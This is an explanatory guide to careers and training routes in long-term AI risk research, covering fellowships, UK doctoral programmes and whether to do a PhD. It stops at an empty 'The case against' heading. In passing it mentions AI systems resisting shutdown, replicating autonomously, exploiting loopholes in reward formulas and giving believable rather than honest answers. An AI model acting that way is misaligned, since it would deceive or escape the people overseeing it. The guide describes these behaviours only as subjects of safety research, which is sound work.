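# Career paths and training routes for researchers working on long-term AI risk

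## The work, the employers and the main ways in

Long-term AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes very large or irreversible harm, for example because people lose control of AI systems. AI safety research aims to reduce that risk. Few people do this research for a living. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, put the number on the technical side at around 300 in 2022. Few universities teach AI safety as a separate subject. Newcomers enter through ordinary graduate study in computer science or machine learning (the branch of computing in which programs learn from data), through short mentored fellowships, or by being hired as engineers.

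Loss of control has more than one definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, sets a lower threshold, which is met when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

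People who spend years training for this work are taking a side on an open question, since experts disagree widely about how likely the risks are, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that overestimating the risk could draw regulators away from harms that are nearer and easier to measure.

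### What the researchers do

Technical research is about AI systems themselves, and governance research is about the rules and institutions around them. Technical work ranges from experiments on existing systems to mathematics about systems not yet built.

An early OpenAI project illustrates the experimental side of the work. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and a formula, the reward function, scores what it does. The researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, but a formula for a good backflip proved hard to write. So they showed a person two examples of the robot's movements side by side and asked which was better. After a few hundred such choices, the system had learned a usable reward function from the answers. Daniel Ziegler, then an engineer on OpenAI's safety team, described the project to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming?*, an 80,000 Hours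 podcast interview. He expected that any goal written by hand for a powerful system would have loopholes that the system would exploit, and the backflip was practice for solving that problem. Experimenters now also study dangerous behaviour directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists resistance to shutdown and autonomous replication among the behaviours they examine.

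Theoretical work includes research on eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of the first report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The problem is how developers could train an AI system to report honestly what it has worked out when its users cannot check it. Rewarding the answers that people judge to be true is not enough, because a system can earn the reward with answers that people merely find believable. Researchers work on the problem mostly on paper, proposing a training method and then looking for a case in which it would fail. Other theorists prove theorems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives mathematicians a set of open problems to start with and advises them to reduce a problem to its simplest interesting case.

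Governance research can start from a legal term that lacks a workable definition. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report, and the EU code requires companies to assess the risk of it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a definition clear enough to act on, both in writing about AI and in other safety-critical industries, and found none. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) later adopted the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and based an incident response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

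The daily work on these projects has little in common. Catherine Olsson, a research engineer at Google Brain in 2018, told Wiblin and Harris that AI safety was "definitely not one field", and that the skills needed depend heavily on the path. Advice on how to get in is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which kind of work it applies to.

Research leads choose the questions and direct projects, while research contributors design, run and analyse experiments within a direction someone else has set. According to 80,000 Hours, leads on experimental teams spend less time programming than contributors and need more theoretical understanding and better judgement about what is worth trying; contributors have to be very good programmers, and many are software engineers by trade. Theoretical research has few contributor posts, and most of them are probably for doctoral students. The vast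 majority of leads have a doctorate, though some contributors become leads without one. At some large companies, the line between the two roles has blurred.

### Who employs them

Four kinds of organisation hire for this work: AI companies, non-profits, government bodies and universities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does its own safety research, as do its largest counterparts, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR, a non-profit research group, tests whether the most advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The UK's AI Security Institute does research inside government and advises policymakers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, works on making AI safe and beneficial.

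80,000 Hours guesses that universities pay less than companies and non-profits, but the choice between employers involves more than pay. AI companies build the systems that worry safety researchers, and 80,000 Hours warns that a job at one carries some risk of doing harm. Government institutes differ in what they cover. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that South Korea's institute includes loss of control in its mandate, whereas the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. University researchers often do relevant work without calling it safety, so a student who searches only for that label will miss possible supervisors. Most of the jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

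### The usual steps, and who skips them

The standard route is an introductory course or self-study, then a part-time project under a mentor, then a full-time fellowship or a degree, and then a job.

People who teach themselves for technical work learn Python, some calculus, linear algebra and probability, and then deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Organised courses teach some of the same material and add the arguments about risk. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, lists AI strategy and governance courses from BlueDot, a training organisation. It also lists ARENA, a bootcamp for engineers in London that lasts four to five weeks. ARENA publishes its whole curriculum, so people who do not get a place can work through it alone.

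The next step is a part-time project, which newcomers can do while studying or working. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, pairs them with mentors for a first piece of research. By the end, they have work to show and a better idea of whether research suits them.

The next step is a full-time research fellowship or doctorate. Fellowships are mostly paid and last from ten weeks to about five months. MATS, a large one in Berkeley and London, runs for twelve weeks with an optional extension. A doctorate takes four to six years. Some people do both, in either order. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey report on the early cohorts, describes one former fellow who was back at Imperial College London, trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a doctoral project, and another who was about to join Anthropic and pause a doctorate for the foreseeable future.

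Experienced software engineers can skip more of the usual training than other entrants. According to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), some engineering posts on safety teams require no background in machine learning, and a programmer who could pass a Google interview might be ready to apply at once. The guide's example for posts that do require it is Ziegler, who asked the head of OpenAI's safety team in January 2018 what to learn. He then spent about six weeks full-time studying deep reinforcement learning with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers and implemented a handful of the main algorithms, taking two to ten days on each and debugging one until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's own version. He interviewed and got the job without a fellowship or a doctorate.

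Ziegler's case proves that the short route existed, but it is weak evidence of how often that route works. He had a computer science degree from MIT and had started a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford before he dropped out, and his story is in the guide because it ended well.

80,000 Hours has reported the level at which some employers would consider direct applicants, though these accounts are now some years old. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a research engineer candidate who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic described the standard as being able to write a complex new feature or fix a very serious bug in a major machine-learning library within a few weeks. ARC, which hired for theoretical work, was open in 2023 to people with no research background.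 It looked for applicants who were creative, had experience with algorithms or proofs, knew a broad range of mathematics and had thought at length about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend.

### How the routes came about

Ten years ago the advice was to go to university. Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, gave undergraduates a reading list of textbooks on machine learning, statistics, game theory and logic, and told them to choose harder courses over easier ones. He called a doctorate "usually a prerequisite" for a research job and suggested gaining expertise in an established area first, then turning to safety in the last year or two. The only structured alternative he described at any length was Google's year-long residency, which taught deep learning in general. 80,000 Hours published the syllabus and marked it as out of date in April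 2024.

By 2018 the advice had broadened. 80,000 Hours interviewed Leike that March on how to become an alignment researcher, and in November it published Olsson's guide for engineers and a podcast with her and Ziegler. The guide estimated that learning to build and debug machine-learning algorithms would take at least 200 hours of focused work, compared with the years that Leike had in mind. According to a note from February 2022, the need for engineers seemed even greater, and newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide had implied.

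The mentored fellowship began in the winter of 2021–22, when a Stanford group ran a trial of what it called ML Alignment Theory Scholars, later MATS, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. Each participant rewrote and extended an existing piece of alignment research, and Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to original work, according to the organisers' *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) announced the next round, with six mentors and a programme consisting of four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week trial with a mentor, and eight weeks of research in Berkeley. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022) listed 17 mentors. By the summer of 2025 there were 57 mentors and 98 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.

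Philanthropy paid for much of the early growth. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records $1,008,127 in grants for the fellowship's second cohort alone. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so the best-known fellowship and the best-known adviser on these careers have shared a funder.

AI companies have since opened programmes of their own. cleverhack lists the Anthropic Fellows Program and a recent addition, the Anthropic Residency, which is a paid placement for established technical leaders. MATS has also added a salaried residency of six to 24 months for researchers with their own agenda. Both residencies are more senior than the fellowship. The only options at that level in the 2016 syllabus were a doctorate and a job.

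### Two faults in the evidence

Much of what anyone knows about these routes comes from following up the people who took them. Such figures have two common faults.

The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened to a person afterwards and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of Scared Straight, an American programme meant to keep children out of crime. Offending fell among the children who took part, so the programme looked like a success. But offending fell faster in a comparison group, so on balance the programme had made things worse.

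Fellowships are open to the same mistake, since they choose people who already look likely to succeed. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later. If 60 of them would have done so anyway, the fellowship added 20 people to the field, but if only 10 would have, it added 70. Nobody can tell which is true without a comparison group. Programmes often ask former fellows to judge how much difference the programme made, but *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, cautions that such answers are subjective, not controlled estimates.

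A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not saved 100 additional lives if another surgeon would have taken the post. 80,000 Hours once emphasized this argument but gave it less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), partly because employers who cannot find a suitable substitute for a skilled candidate often leave the post empty.

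The other fault is response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, in a job, an internship or independently. But only 72 people answered, 46% of the alumni of the first four cohorts. This means that about 56 of roughly 157 alumni were known to be doing such work. The true share would be 36% if none of the 85 who did not answer were doing it, and 90% if all of them were. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes the respondents to the later survey as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. If the earlier survey's respondents were skewed in the same way, the true share is below 78%, but how far below cannot be calculated from the answers alone.

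## What universities offer: an inventory of programmes

Anyone can check a list of degree programmes against what universities publish. As of October 2026, the list is very short. York and King's College London still recruit for doctorates whose stated subject is AI safety. An older centre, which King's runs with Imperial College London, still has students but took its last publicly funded intake in 2023. None of the three programmes has long-term AI risk as its main subject.

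### What counts as a dedicated programme

This inventory includes only programmes that lead to a degree and have AI safety in their title or stated focus. General AI degrees with a safety module are excluded.

Most new master's degrees about AI and society don't meet the second condition. Oxford will teach a 12-month MSc in Law, Governance and AI from 2027–28, according to the University of Oxford's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc to prepare future leaders*. Imperial's course combines technical training with economics, law and governance, according to Lee and Singleton's *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree focused on AI’s economic and policy impact*. The University of Leeds scheduled an MSc in AI Ethics and Society for September 2026. A student might write a dissertation on loss of control in any of these, but the degrees are about how societies should use and regulate AI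 in general.

Other programmes use words close to "safe". Edinburgh has a doctoral training centre for "responsible and trustworthy" language processing, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Responsible Natural Language Processing*. Doctoral training centres are a UK scheme that funds and teaches yearly cohorts of doctoral students on one theme. Cambridge announced a part-time master's in the responsible use of AI that would start in 2021, according to the student newspaper Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*. Treating "responsible" and "trustworthy" as synonyms for "safe" would probably raise the count of open programmes from two to three or four.

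MBZUAI, an AI university in the United Arab Emirates, has a new doctorate in human-computer interaction. Human-AI alignment is only one of its six topics, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI launches first PhD in human-computer interaction*, so the programme does not count here.

The most borderline entry in this inventory is the newer programme at King's College London, a doctorate in Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (STaR-AI). Some of its projects develop ways to certify that AI systems are safe, while others study the effect of AI on work. We include it because its title mentions safety, although a student could spend the whole doctorate on a different subject.

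A stricter rule, admitting only programmes that require every student to work on existential risk, would leave this list empty. For its doctoral scholarships, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI risk, defines AI existential safety research in *Technical PhD Fellowships* as research on catastrophes that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Work on stopping self-driving cars from colliding would qualify only if it were part of a coherent plan for applying the results to existential risk.

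Both open programmes are in England. New degrees in North America include a general master's in AI, described in Columbia University's *New Artificial Intelligence MS Degree Bridges Disciplines, Including Public Health*, and a nine-month master's in applied AI for scientists, which UC Irvine (2025) announced for autumn 2026. Neither is about safety. The count of two open programmes is a minimum because it comes mainly from announcements in English and covers continental Europe and Asia thinly, so it could be missing a degree in Beijing or Zurich.

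### York: safety assurance

York's programme, SAINTS (Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems), fits the definition best. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, chose it in 2023 as one of 12 doctoral training centres in AI that would share £117 million. It was the one on safety, and others covered healthcare, agriculture, the media and the environment, according to the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023).

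The University of York's PhD programme in safe AI took its first students in September 2024. It takes about 12 a year and plans to admit 60 over five years, according to the questions and answers in the university's *SAINTS CDT*. Applications for 2026 entry have closed, and those for 2027 open in November or December 2026, according to its *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. The 2027 entrants will be the fourth of the five cohorts originally planned. Students pay no fees and receive a tax-free £20,780 a year, but York has few funded places for applicants from abroad.

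Taught courses and teamwork fill much of the first six months. After that the students mostly do research, some of it at the centre's partners, which include companies, regulators and charities. Students come from law, philosophy, sociology and the health sciences as well as computer science, and York runs a programming bootcamp for those who need it. The usual entry requirement is a first-class degree, or an upper second with a master's.

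Most of the research is on safety assurance, which means building an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and updating it as the system and its surroundings change. One paper on York's introductory reading list covers safety in the design of a machine-learning system for treating sepsis.

This work partly overlaps with long-term AI risk. One of York's two research themes covers effective human oversight and the safe transfer of control between people and machines, both of which would matter more if the machines were far more capable. The reading list also includes *Concrete problems in AI safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. But much of the rest is about hospitals, self-driving vehicles and legal liability.

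Applicants to York cannot be sure which part of the subject they will work on, which is a risk for anyone who wants to work only on loss of control. York asks them for an expression of interest linked to one of its themes. Staff read these without knowing who wrote them, then invite the best candidates to York for group discussions and an interview. Applicants do not choose a supervisor or write a research proposal, because York settles the projects after it has made its offers. What a student can study then depends partly on the data and case studies available.

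### King's and Imperial: symbolic methods

The Safe and Trusted AI centre at King's and Imperial takes a different approach to making AI safe. Its students work on symbolic AI, in which people represent knowledge and rules explicitly, for example as statements in logic. Neural networks store what they have learned as very large sets of numbers that people cannot read directly.

The advantage of an explicit model is that researchers can verify it, or prove that it meets a stated requirement. They can also give users explanations that make sense to them, according to the STAI CDT's *PhD programme*. But a proof covers only requirements that somebody has written down, so it would not have helped the OpenAI researchers who could not write a formula for a good backflip.

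Students at the centre take technical courses in these methods along with training in ethics and philosophy. They also do a group project with industrial partners and can take internships.

UKRI funded five yearly cohorts from 2019, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI)*, a directory of research centres. The STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023) reports that the last cohort had 20 students. For October 2024, the centre advertised "at least 4" places at King's, funded from other sources. Those students would join the same training, according to the STAI CDT's *Apply Now*. Unlike York, the centre asked for a research proposal of three to four pages and let applicants suggest their own project. It did not expect them to have published anything.

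King's has since built STaR-AI on this experience and brought in its law school and its digital humanities department. It is unclear how many students STaR-AI will take.

News items from the STAI CDT suggest that its students' subjects vary widely. One student studied when people want an explanation from a robot, and another asked farm workers about fruit-picking machines. Some work is closer to long-term risk. Patrick Henriksen wrote his thesis on verifying and repairing neural networks, and Richard Willis left for a postdoctoral post on a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. The centre picks which students to write about, so the news items cannot show what share of its students do such work.

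### Valencia: a diploma in AI evaluation

The newest academic course in the area is a non-degree course in AI evaluation, the study of how to measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. Forty people took it between February and May 2026. They spent 90 hours on online work, 20 on practical courses and 40 at a final week in Valencia, according to the organisers' description, *The world’s first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation*.

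The course leads to an "Expert Diploma" worth 15 European credits, where a full academic year is worth 60. A credit normally represents 25 to 30 hours of work, including private study, so the advertised 150 hours probably leaves out much of that study.

ValgrAI awards the diploma. It is a non-profit foundation whose members are the regional government, companies and the region's five public universities, according to the Generalitat Valenciana's *Valgrai*. The Universitat Politècnica de València says one of its professors, José Hernández-Orallo, was the driving force behind the course. Coefficient Giving, which also funded MATS, paid for every place.

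*Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026) reports that more than 600 people applied for the diploma, so fewer than one in 15 got in. Mason-Williams was already a doctoral student at the Safe and Trusted AI centre when he took it. He used the final week to present a project with Microsoft Research on how the behaviour of large AI models affects their performance on reasoning tasks. The organisers hope that the diploma will lead to the first master's degree in the subject and are advertising a second cohort.

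### How the number of places compares

York's intake is in line with that of other doctoral training centres. Edinburgh's, for example, planned to take about the same number in its first year, 10 to 12 students. Doctoral training in safety is scarce because so few centres teach it.

General AI programmes can also be larger. Yau (2026), a director of Oxford's new Fundamentals of AI centre, writes in *Building PhD Programmes* that the centre will fund up to 100 doctoral students over five intakes between 2025 and 2029. That is up to 20 a year, compared with York's 12. According to the University of Oxford's *Fundamentals of AI Centre for Doctoral Training*, the students will work on the theory and methods of AI, with a view to applications in health, food, energy and government. Ordinary computer science departments admit many additional doctoral students.

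### The usual substitute: an ordinary department

Most people who want to do a doctorate on long-term AI risk apply to an ordinary department and look for a supervisor who works on it or is open to it. Their degree is in computer science or a related subject, and only the thesis is about safety.

The Future of Life Institute's list of its technical doctoral fellows shows where some of these students go. The 15 fellows are at eight universities, with six at the University of California, Berkeley, and two each at Stanford and Cambridge. None is at York, King's or Imperial. The comparison is not quite fair, because the doctoral training centres pay their own students, who have less need of an outside scholarship, and York had no students before 2024. Still, these fellows, whose stated aim was to work on existential risk, found places to do it without a dedicated programme.

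Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is the obvious example of a university group working on long-term AI risk. Zhijing Jin, who received one of the institute's 2022 awards, is now an assistant professor at Toronto. Her lab's papers on the institute's list include one on making language models safer and one that tests whether a simulated society of AI agents can share a resource without exhausting it. Others, on political bias and content moderation, are further from long-term risk. Hernández-Orallo, who works on AI evaluation, is at VRAIN, an AI institute at the Universitat Politècnica de València, and is also director of research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

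Students in ordinary departments may have few colleagues who share their interests, so some look for them elsewhere. Stephen Casper at MIT, Cynthia Chen at ETH Zurich and Usman Anwar at Cambridge, all fellows of the institute, worked together on a paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train the backflip. Short fellowships also bring such students together.

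An outside scholarship can make it easier to choose a supervisor, because the student no longer depends on the supervisor's grants. The Future of Life Institute's scholarship covers fees for five years, pays $40,000 a year at universities in the US, the UK and Canada, and adds $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. Shortlisted candidates could also reclaim the cost of applying to up to five doctoral programmes.

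Fellows who join Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI within two years of finishing must give half their gross pay to a charity. The institute believes that a fellow who works for a company racing to build human-level AI, without pushing for strong binding regulation, does more harm than good, even on a safety team. This condition rules the scholarship out for many people who hope to work on safety at one of these companies.

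The institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has given no date for reopening. The pause also covers its doctoral fellowships in US–China AI governance. Students who apply this year will probably have to rely on funding from their department, a research council or a supervisor's grant.

### Why there are so few programmes

The clearest evidence suggests that funding limits the number of places. The Safe and Trusted AI centre took 20 new students in the last year of its UKRI grant and advertised at least four places for the next. York's funding also covers a fixed number of cohorts, so its intake could fall too when that funding ends.

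A shortage of qualified academics is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, state that the field lacks researchers with the necessary technical skills and recommend programmes to train more. Their survey asked experts which areas of research would do most to reduce severe harm and where $10 million would make a difference, but it did not test whether there is a shortage. Only 53 of the 515 people they invited took part. The organisers in Valencia also report a shortage of evaluation experts, but they have an interest in reporting one because they are promoting a course.

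If there is a shortage of supervisors, it will end slowly, because future supervisors are still doctoral students today. Jin's move from scholarship holder to assistant professor is an early example of the supply growing.

Another possible cause is that the subject is young and people disagree about what belongs in it. O'Brien and colleagues divided technical work on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas. They encouraged experts to rate only the areas they knew, and each expert rated about five on average. A department designing a core syllabus would have to choose from a list that few people know in full. York built its course on safety engineering and King's built its older one on logic, and much of the work at both falls outside the Future of Life Institute's definition. This shows that a syllabus would be hard to agree on, but not that any university dropped a degree for that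 reason.

Setting up a programme is slow and unrewarding work, but this cannot explain why safety has fewer programmes than other AI subjects, because anyone who starts a new degree faces the same obstacles. Yau calls the work time-consuming, emotionally demanding and often invisible, and says this is one reason why many academics avoid it. On an earlier doctoral programme, in health data, he needed about two years to find a way of choosing students that he was happy with. Yet he was writing about health data and general AI, where programmes do exist. The work can also go faster once the money is there, as at York, which had its first students within a year of the funding announcement.

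The way the UK funds doctoral training centres may be a better explanation. Applicants for a centre have to show a national need for people with the training, normally through industry support, according to the Geospatial AI CDT's *What is a CDT?*. Companies can promise money, internships or the use of their facilities. A hospital supplier or a robot maker has more reason to support research on the safety of its products than research on systems that do not exist yet. This would help explain why York's centre concentrates on autonomous systems already in use or close to it, though no record of a rejected bid confirms it.

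Lack of access to the most advanced models, and to the computing power needed to study them, is the weakest explanation, because a department could teach safety assurance, verification or the theory of alignment without either. It surely limits some experiments, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments subsidise access for researchers.

### Whether a separate degree is a good idea

More dedicated degrees would not necessarily help. The main argument against them is that general training transfers better. A student who knows machine learning and statistics well can move between safety problems, or to another field if the risks turn out to be smaller than expected. Leike's 2016 advice to start in an established area fits this view.

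A specialised syllabus can also go out of date. The Safe and Trusted AI centre chose symbolic methods in 2019, three years before ChatGPT drew wide attention to large language models. One of its students has since published research on why ChatGPT gives different answers to the same request.

That student's change of direction also supports the reply. A British doctorate is mostly research, so students can follow the subject as it changes. Even at York, the heavily taught part lasts only six months of the four years, and students can also use the facilities of their own discipline's department. They give up little general training and get to work alongside lawyers, philosophers and engineers whom they might not meet in a computer science department.

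The objection applies more strongly to a master's degree. Taught courses usually take up most of the year, so each safety course replaces a course on something else. A diploma like Valencia's avoids the problem because students can take it in addition to a general degree.

For a doctorate, the choice of question may matter more than the title of the degree. Yau argues that programmes should make room for students who want to choose their own questions, while accepting that others do well on projects a supervisor has already planned. Someone with a firm idea about long-term risk could therefore be better suited to an ordinary department with a willing supervisor than to a dedicated centre that settles projects after admission. Someone still looking for a question might prefer the centre. It is too early to compare graduates' careers, because York's first full-time students are not due to finish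 until 2028.

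## Whether to do a doctorate: statistics, arguments and career histories

Most research leads in AI safety have a doctorate, but many research contributors do not. The decision is hardest for someone who hopes to lead research eventually but could get an engineering job or a fellowship much sooner. That person has to judge what they would learn in the extra years and whether human researchers will still be useful when they finish.

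### How applicants get in

North American computing departments made about one doctoral offer for every eight applications in 2025. *Doctoral Programs*, a chapter of the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey, lists 47,267 applications reported by 125 departments and 5,955 offers reported by 141. People usually apply to several departments, so an applicant's chance of getting at least one offer is probably better than one in eight. Domestic applicants received about 16 offers per 100 applications, compared with 12 for applicants from abroad. The totals are incomplete because some departments don't answer the survey. *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (National Academies, 2025) puts the average response rate among American institutions at 73%.

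Rogers-Smith (2022) writes in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* that publications and reference letters mostly decide who gets into doctoral programmes in machine learning. He estimates that an applicant to a top-20 programme needs, very roughly, one workshop paper as first author and one major conference paper as about third author. (Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside a conference, and they usually accept papers more readily.) 80,000 Hours gives the same estimate, but its guide draws heavily on his, so the two count as one opinion.

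According to the Computing Research Association, applications to a fixed group of 63 departments rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, while the number of new computer science students in those departments fell by 15% in the last year. Admission has probably become more competitive as a result.

Rogers-Smith admits that getting two papers before the fourth year of a degree is hard and takes some luck. Papers that come out after the application do not count, so he advises undergraduates to start research in the summers of their second and third years. Some graduates work as research assistants for a year or more before they apply.

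Applicants also need to plan for references, which should come from professors who have seen them do research. 80,000 Hours notes that doctoral students and postdocs are more likely than professors to answer an email from a stranger, but that applicants will eventually need a few professors to vouch for them. It recommends choosing a supervisor with time to spare over a famous one. An early project doesn't have to be about AI safety. Safety internships can even be a worse choice at this stage, because they may offer less mentoring and produce results that are harder to publish.

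British admission can demand less in this respect, as it did at the Safe and Trusted AI centre, where applicants needed no publications.

### Length, pay and leaving early

An American doctorate in computing usually takes more than five years. Median times from the start of the doctoral programme for different groups of 2024 graduates ranged from 5.3 years, in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, to 5.8 years, in its *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The median for computing as a whole was 7.0 years from the start of graduate school, because many students do a master's somewhere else first.

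These numbers come from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, a yearly census of people who complete research doctorates at American universities. It covered 58,131 people in the year to June 2024, and more than 90% of graduates normally respond. The census excludes students who drop out, so it cannot be used to estimate an applicant's chance of finishing.

American doctoral students often spend their first year or two taking classes, and they also have to pass a qualifying exam. British students start research sooner, and a programme such as York's lasts four years. Research includes telling people about the work as well as doing it, and *How to do a PhD in AI safety* warns students not to underestimate the telling.

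A stipend like York's is a small fraction of an engineer's pay. The median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. A new graduate may not mind the difference, because a stipend is more than most students have lived on. For someone already in industry, *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, warns of a massive pay cut. It suggests that engineers who might go back to university keep to a strict budget while they are earning. The cost is higher still for people with children or an established career, whom Yau particularly wants to recruit in *Building PhD Programmes*. He points out that British doctoral students are not employees, and a student with a family to support may mind the lack of a salary more than they value the freedom of not being employed.

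A supervisor affects both how much students learn and how happy they are, but is hard to judge from outside. Nearly everyone who writes about the subject advises asking the supervisor's current and former students. Applicants should find out whether the supervisor has hired for a particular project and how often students get to pursue their own ideas.

Students can also intern at a company or a safety non-profit during the doctorate. An internship may be the main contact with AI safety for students whose supervisor works on another topic, and it can give them access to models and computing power that their university lacks.

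Students leave doctorates early often enough that universities have arrangements for it. American departments generally award a master's degree to those who have done the coursework, and British universities can award an MPhil, a shorter research degree. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says that starting a doctorate without finishing it is sometimes worthwhile.

### What a master's offers on its own

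Computing departments in the US and Canada award about 13 master's degrees for every doctorate. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that departments that answered in both 2024 and 2025 awarded 27,515 master's degrees and 2,048 doctorates in the second year.

Most master's degrees in machine learning prepare students for industry, so 80,000 Hours advises people who want to do a doctorate to look for a research master's, which can give them a first project and a supervisor to write a reference. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* describes master's degrees as more time-efficient than doctorates, but criticises them for making students sit through lectures on things that don't matter.

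A taught master's makes most sense for someone moving from another subject who needs the basics and a recognised qualification. A good programmer who wants to be a contributor may gain little from it, since a job in software or machine-learning engineering teaches much of the same material and pays a salary.

New enrolment in these master's degrees fell by 15% in 2025. Total enrolment also fell, and the Computing Research Association thinks the likely causes include visa and immigration problems and the graduation of large earlier intakes. The drop is therefore poor evidence that students have stopped valuing the degree.

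### The case for a doctorate

Gleave and his co-authors make the case for a doctorate only for people who want to become research leads. They recommend that future contributors join a good engineering team instead, because that is a faster way to learn to build and run experiments.

People who recommend a doctorate mainly argue that it teaches research judgement, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often see within a meeting that it will fail, and explain why. A student who brings one idea a week would get about 25 verdicts in those six months.

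Many students get much less than this. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by a researcher who left a German doctorate in technical AI safety, describes projects that run for months before anyone says whether they are any good, and supervisors who may not know the student's area. Commenting on Gleave's essay, a reader with a doctorate in a related field guessed that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes.

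Gleave and colleagues reply that the alternatives are usually worse. Company managers often set the direction, so engineers get plenty of feedback but little practice in choosing what to work on. Independent researchers can choose any problem but seldom find a mentor, and most people need at least an hour with one every other week. Both essays nonetheless treat a good mentor as the most important factor, so a doctorate with an absent supervisor has little advantage over a job with an attentive manager.

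Judging what will work is also different from judging what will make AI safer, and Gleave and colleagues concede that a typical doctorate does very little to teach students to judge safety. They advise students to go to safety workshops, work from an office shared with safety researchers or do an internship. That advice is hard to follow for students far from San Francisco or London.

Another reader objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that some reward fraud. Gleave accepted much of this but replied that even a mediocre programme teaches useful habits, such as comparing a new method with a simple baseline, repeating an experiment from several random starting points and reporting uncertainty. He often finds these habits missing from safety research by people without such training. He also admitted that he could not separate the effect of training from that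 of admissions, which select people who might have become good researchers anyway.

The next premise is that doctoral students can choose their own questions. A student with guaranteed funding for three to five years has time to try two or more risky lines of research. Yau thinks a doctorate may be the only time in many people's lives when they have this much intellectual freedom.

In practice, a student's freedom to choose what to work on depends on the funding and the supervisor. A professor who has won a grant for a particular project may hire a student to carry it out, and a student whose supervisor dislikes an idea will probably drop it. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also argues that the pressure to publish pushes academics into fashionable topics. An applicant can ask about the funding and the supervisor's interests before accepting a place. The pressure to publish is harder to escape,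 though Gleave and colleagues think it helps students learn to write papers that researchers outside AI safety will read.

The last premise concerns credentials. In 2022 DeepMind required a doctorate for research scientists but not for research engineers, and Rogers-Smith noticed that most people leading projects elsewhere had one too, even where employers did not ask for it. He could also name ten people without doctorates who were doing the work of a research lead. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* adds that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks.)

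None of this shows how much the doctorate itself helps. People with talent and patience for research are more likely to start one, so research leads would tend to have doctorates even if employers ignored them. A future professor needs the degree, and it can add credibility in governance work. In other jobs, research skill probably matters more than the degree.

### The case against

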